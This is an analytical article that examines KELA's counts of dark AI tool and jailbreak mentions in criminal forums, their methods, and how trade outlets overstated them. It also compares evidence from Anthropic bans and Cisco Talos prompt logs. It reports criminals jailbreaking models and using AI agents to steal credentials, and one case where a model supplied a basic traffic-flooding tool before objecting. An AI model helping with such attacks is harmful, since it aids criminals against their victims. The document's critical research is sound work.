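These cases give less support to what KELA says about self-hosting. The criminals in Check Point's spring digest used a commercial product, and everyone Anthropic caught was necessarily using one too. Check Point Research said in July that AI had become a "live attack operator" for ordinary criminals, but that most still preferred jailbroken mainstream models to self-hosted ones.

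One of Anthropic's cases also shows criminals using stolen AI access as KELA had warned. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In other break-ins, the attackers stole their victims' AI API keys, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

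## What do the growth figures measure, and how did the press repeat them?

KELA's most repeated AI figure, the 200% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools, comes from its keyword counts of 1,632 mentions in 2023 and 5,214 in 2024. Mentions rose from an average of between four and five a day to about 14 across all the searched sources combined.

A tripling from a small base can reflect a real change, but it can also come from a few people posting often. One seller posting the same advert in 14 Telegram channels every day would account for nearly all of the 2024 total.

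### Three counts and several percentages

In early 2025, KELA published three counts of criminals' talk about AI. The first two in the table are from the *2025 AI Threat Report*, and the third is from *The State of Cybercrime 2024*.

| What KELA searched for | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of dark AI tools | 1,632 | 5,214 | 219% |
| "Jailbreak" together with a chatbot's name | 2,747 | 4,167 | 52% |
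| Names of AI models together with words such as "jailbreak" or "exploit" | 682 | 1,323 | 94% |

The percentages vary slightly because of rounding. KELA gives the rise for dark AI tools as 219% beside the counts and 200% in its summary, so the 200% in the headline understates the increase. The rise for jailbreaks is 51.7%, which appears as 52% in the summary, 51% in the body of the report and 50% in Kishon's blog post.

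The difference between the second and third rows is harder to explain. For the second, KELA searched for three chatbots and apparently only one keyword. For the third, it searched for five families of models (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Llama) and variations of at least two keywords. The broader search should have found more mentions, but it found less than a third as many in 2024. KELA may have searched fewer sources for it, counted differently or used a stricter query than the one it describes. The two searches were similar and covered the same two years, but they gave growth rates of 52% and 94%.

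### What KELA leaves out

Another researcher would need the full list of names to repeat the count of dark AI tools. Kishon lists WormGPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT, FraudGPT "and others". If the others include products that first appeared in 2024, there was less to find in 2023.

KELA also doesn't make clear which sources it searched. It says in one place that the mentions were in cybercrime forums and in another that they were in its data lake, which holds much more than forum posts. If KELA added forums or channels to its collection during 2024, the count would have risen even if criminals' interests had stayed the same. KELA doesn't give the total number of posts in each year, so a reader can't work out what share of them mentioned a dark AI tool.

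KELA also does not say whether it removed duplicates, shared news stories or adverts for fake products. This matters because, by KELA's own account, many of the tools on the market are scams. An advert for a fake WormGPT counts as a mention, and so does the post in which the ransomware group Kill Security mocked one. A sceptic's post calling WormGPT useless would also have added to KELA's total. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, which revisited selected forums about a year after a first study in November 2023, found that many criminals were still sceptical about AI, though slightly less so than before.

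Hughes and colleagues were more open about the method of their forum study. They published their keywords and named their source, CrimeBB, a collection of forum posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. The keywords include "model" and "prompt", ordinary words that must bring in many irrelevant threads, but readers can see that problem because the list is public. The researchers also read a sample of threads closely instead of relying on the count.

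The finding that discussion of dark AI tools had declined since early 2024 could be consistent with KELA's growth figures, which compare yearly totals. If discussion peaked early in 2024 and then fell, the total for 2024 could still be well above the total for 2023.

### Two worked examples

Two rough calculations illustrate how much the missing details could matter. They cannot correct KELA's figures, because only KELA has the data needed to do that.

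KELA says sellers began promoting both WormGPT and FraudGPT in July 2023, so there was little or nothing to say about either tool in the first half of that year. If all 1,632 mentions in 2023 came between July and December, they would average 272 a month. The 5,214 mentions in 2024 average about 435 a month, so the monthly rate would have grown by about 60%, compared with 219% for the annual total.

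The true figure could be higher or lower than 60%. If some of the 2023 mentions were of other tools and came before July, the rate in the second half of the year was below 272 and growth since then was larger. Still, a comparison of full years counts the months before the two best-known products went on sale as months of low interest.

The second example is Gemini's change of name. KELA prints its jailbreak query under a chart as "jailbreak & ChatGPT OR Claude OR Gemini". Gemini was still called Bard in 2023, so a post about jailbreaking it that year would normally have used the old name and would not have matched the query unless it also named ChatGPT or Claude. A similar post in 2024 would usually have used the name "Gemini" and matched.

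The number of posts this affected is unknown. If it was 300, the 2023 count should have been 3,047, and the growth would fall from 52% to 37%. If it was 30, the growth would still be about 50%. ChatGPT was by far the most popular target, so the effect may well be small, but KELA could have avoided it by adding one word to the query.

The query is also ambiguous as printed. Many search systems would return posts containing both "jailbreak" and "ChatGPT", plus every post containing "Claude" or "Gemini". Gemini is also a cryptocurrency exchange, which criminals might discuss for reasons unrelated to AI. The totals are low enough to suggest that KELA required "jailbreak" in every case, but readers have to infer this.

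### Other ways of measuring

Other companies' counts differ greatly from KELA's. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026, which is over 120,000 a day compared with KELA's 14 a day.

Flashpoint's figure covers a later period and any criminal use of AI, while KELA's covers a list of product names. Flashpoint also used software that analyses language. It says the trade in criminal AI tools is concentrated on Telegram, followed by Reddit, GitHub and Pastebin. It describes heavy spamming on these sites, so the 22 million probably includes many copies of the same adverts. The count is good evidence that AI is a common subject in criminal channels, but it doesn't measure how many people are involved or how many attacks they carry out.

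*Threat Zone 2026* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, draws on more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. That figure is the number of posts BI.ZONE's analysts examined, so it can't be compared directly with KELA's 5,214, and a single sample can't measure growth. The sample is more useful for showing what criminals discuss, such as jailbreaking, uncensored models and tools that automate attacks. BI.ZONE also experimented with the most widely discussed uncensored models, which provides evidence that a keyword count can't.

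Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned. They are evidence of how people used AI rather than how they talked about it, so they can show changes in behaviour that KELA's method would miss. Using its own scoring system, Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, compared with 56% from the next six. AI-assisted phishing became less common, while more attackers used AI to find valid accounts inside networks they had already entered.

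Anthropic can only ban the accounts it catches, and some of the rise in risk could come from better detection of serious attackers. The 832 accounts are only a selection of those it banned, and they don't cover the use of other companies' models, so the figure doesn't measure how many criminals use AI, or even how many accounts Anthropic banned.

Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat intelligence group, studied a different kind of record: the logs of users' prompts that AI programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the machines where they run. Talos collected logs that attackers had exposed online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The attackers weren't advertising anything or trying to impress other forum members, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

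Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes several of these people in detail. One was developing a tool to flood targets with traffic but seemed to understand little of the code. This person already appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model eventually objected, but only after supplying the basic tool. Another, a French speaker, used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing credentials. Axios reported that the system scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54 of them. Talos judged this attacker fairly inexperienced at programming but more capable at running an intrusion.

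These cases support KELA's claim about inexperienced attackers better than the examples in KELA's own report do. But Cisco Talos also found that novices ended up with limited tools they could hardly improve, while skilled attackers gained far more. The logs come only from people careless enough to expose them, so they can't show how common such cases are.

Neither of these two attackers needed to write anything on a forum. Someone with a capable coding agent has less reason to ask other criminals for help or to buy a chatbot from them. Flashpoint makes a similar argument about criminals who run models on their own machines, and warns of a "major visibility gap". If Flashpoint is right, forum counts could fall while criminals use AI more, and its own figure of 22 million would have the same weakness as KELA's 5,214. Check Point's research casts doubt on how many criminals have made self-hosted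 models work well. But the gap would exist even without self-hosting, because subscribing to an ordinary commercial model leaves no trace on a forum either.

### From mentions to criminals

KELA was the first to overstate its own figure, announcing a "200% Surge in Cybercriminals Seeking AI to Launch Attacks" in the headline of its press release for the *2025 AI Threat Report* (KELA, 2025). The release's first paragraph refers instead to mentions on forums, which is closer to what KELA counted. The headline implies that KELA counted people seeking AI, but KELA measured neither the number of people nor their intentions. One person can post a hundred mentions, and someone who mentions WormGPT may be selling it, looking for it or mocking it.

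The release gives percentages but not counts, so a journalist had to open the report to learn that the final count was 5,214. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* evidently draws on the report, because it gives the rise as 219%, a figure that isn't in the release. The article also keeps the word "mentions" in its headline and text.

SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) came out on the day of the release. It also kept the word "mentions" and attributed the data to KELA's own monitoring of forums, Telegram channels and criminals' activity. But it repeated as fact KELA's claim that the tools help unskilled attackers.

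Coverage of the figures became even less accurate as outlets repeated one another. SC Media's *Malicious AI tools, AI jailbreaks increasingly sought by cybercriminals* credits SiliconANGLE for the growth figures and adds that "intrusions" increasingly involved tools such as FraudGPT and WormGPT. KELA counted posts, not intrusions, and its report identifies no victim of either tool.

Dataconomy's article follows SiliconANGLE's closely for several paragraphs, then adds its own conclusions. It says criminals are "perfecting their AI hacking methods" and the growth in jailbreak methods "significantly outweighs the counter-interventions". KELA's figures support neither statement. KELA counted posts containing the word "jailbreak", not jailbreak methods or how many of them work, and it didn't count countermeasures.

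GBHackers' *Malicious AI Tools See 200% Surge as ChatGPT Jailbreaking Talks Increase* (2025) has the most confused version. The headline applies the 200% to the tools themselves, which would mean there were three times as many of them. The text never mentions the 200%, or the 52% also in the headline. It covers KELA's other report, *The State of Cybercrime 2024*, and gives that report's 94% rise in discussions about exploiting AI models. A reader would naturally assume that the headline and the text describe the same research.

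CIO Influence reprinted KELA's release almost word for word. None of the other five outlets printed the counts of mentions, although GBHackers printed KELA's counts of stolen ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. None of the five quoted anyone outside KELA, and all but GBHackers used the same quotation from Kishon, that criminals are "building entire sections in the underground ecosystem" for AI-powered crime. They could easily have found a sceptic, since Sophos and Trend Micro had already published doubts about criminals' use of AI.

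The 200% figure seems to have stayed mostly in the trade press, and its main readers were people who buy or sell security products. There is no clear sign that a large general news organisation or a government body relied on it, so its influence on public debate or policy was probably modest.

### Coverage in 2026

The trade press was no more critical of the 2026 reports. Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats* reads much like a press release. It repeats Carmiel's 80% figure without saying which operations he meant. It also says KELA "confirms" that major groups are running large parts of their operations with almost no human help. "Confirms" suggests that KELA checked somebody else's finding, but the article cites no source other than KELA.

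BriefGlance's *Cybercrime's AI Shift* (2026) goes further and presents KELA's main claims about AI-driven attacks and stolen credentials as "Expert Consensus". That label is wrong because the claims come from one company's report, and specialists had openly disagreed about how autonomous the best-known AI attack was.

Manufacturing.net ran a notice of two short paragraphs about the July report on AI agents. The notice, *AI Threat Landscape Report*, has KELA's byline instead of a journalist's. It says that open models are "putting elite capabilities in low-skill hands" but gives no figures to support this.

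In March 2025, KELA said it expected both its counts, for jailbreaks and dark AI tools, to be "much higher" that year. KELA gives no new figure for either in the public highlights of its July 2026 report, which instead give numbers for infected machines and stolen session cookies.
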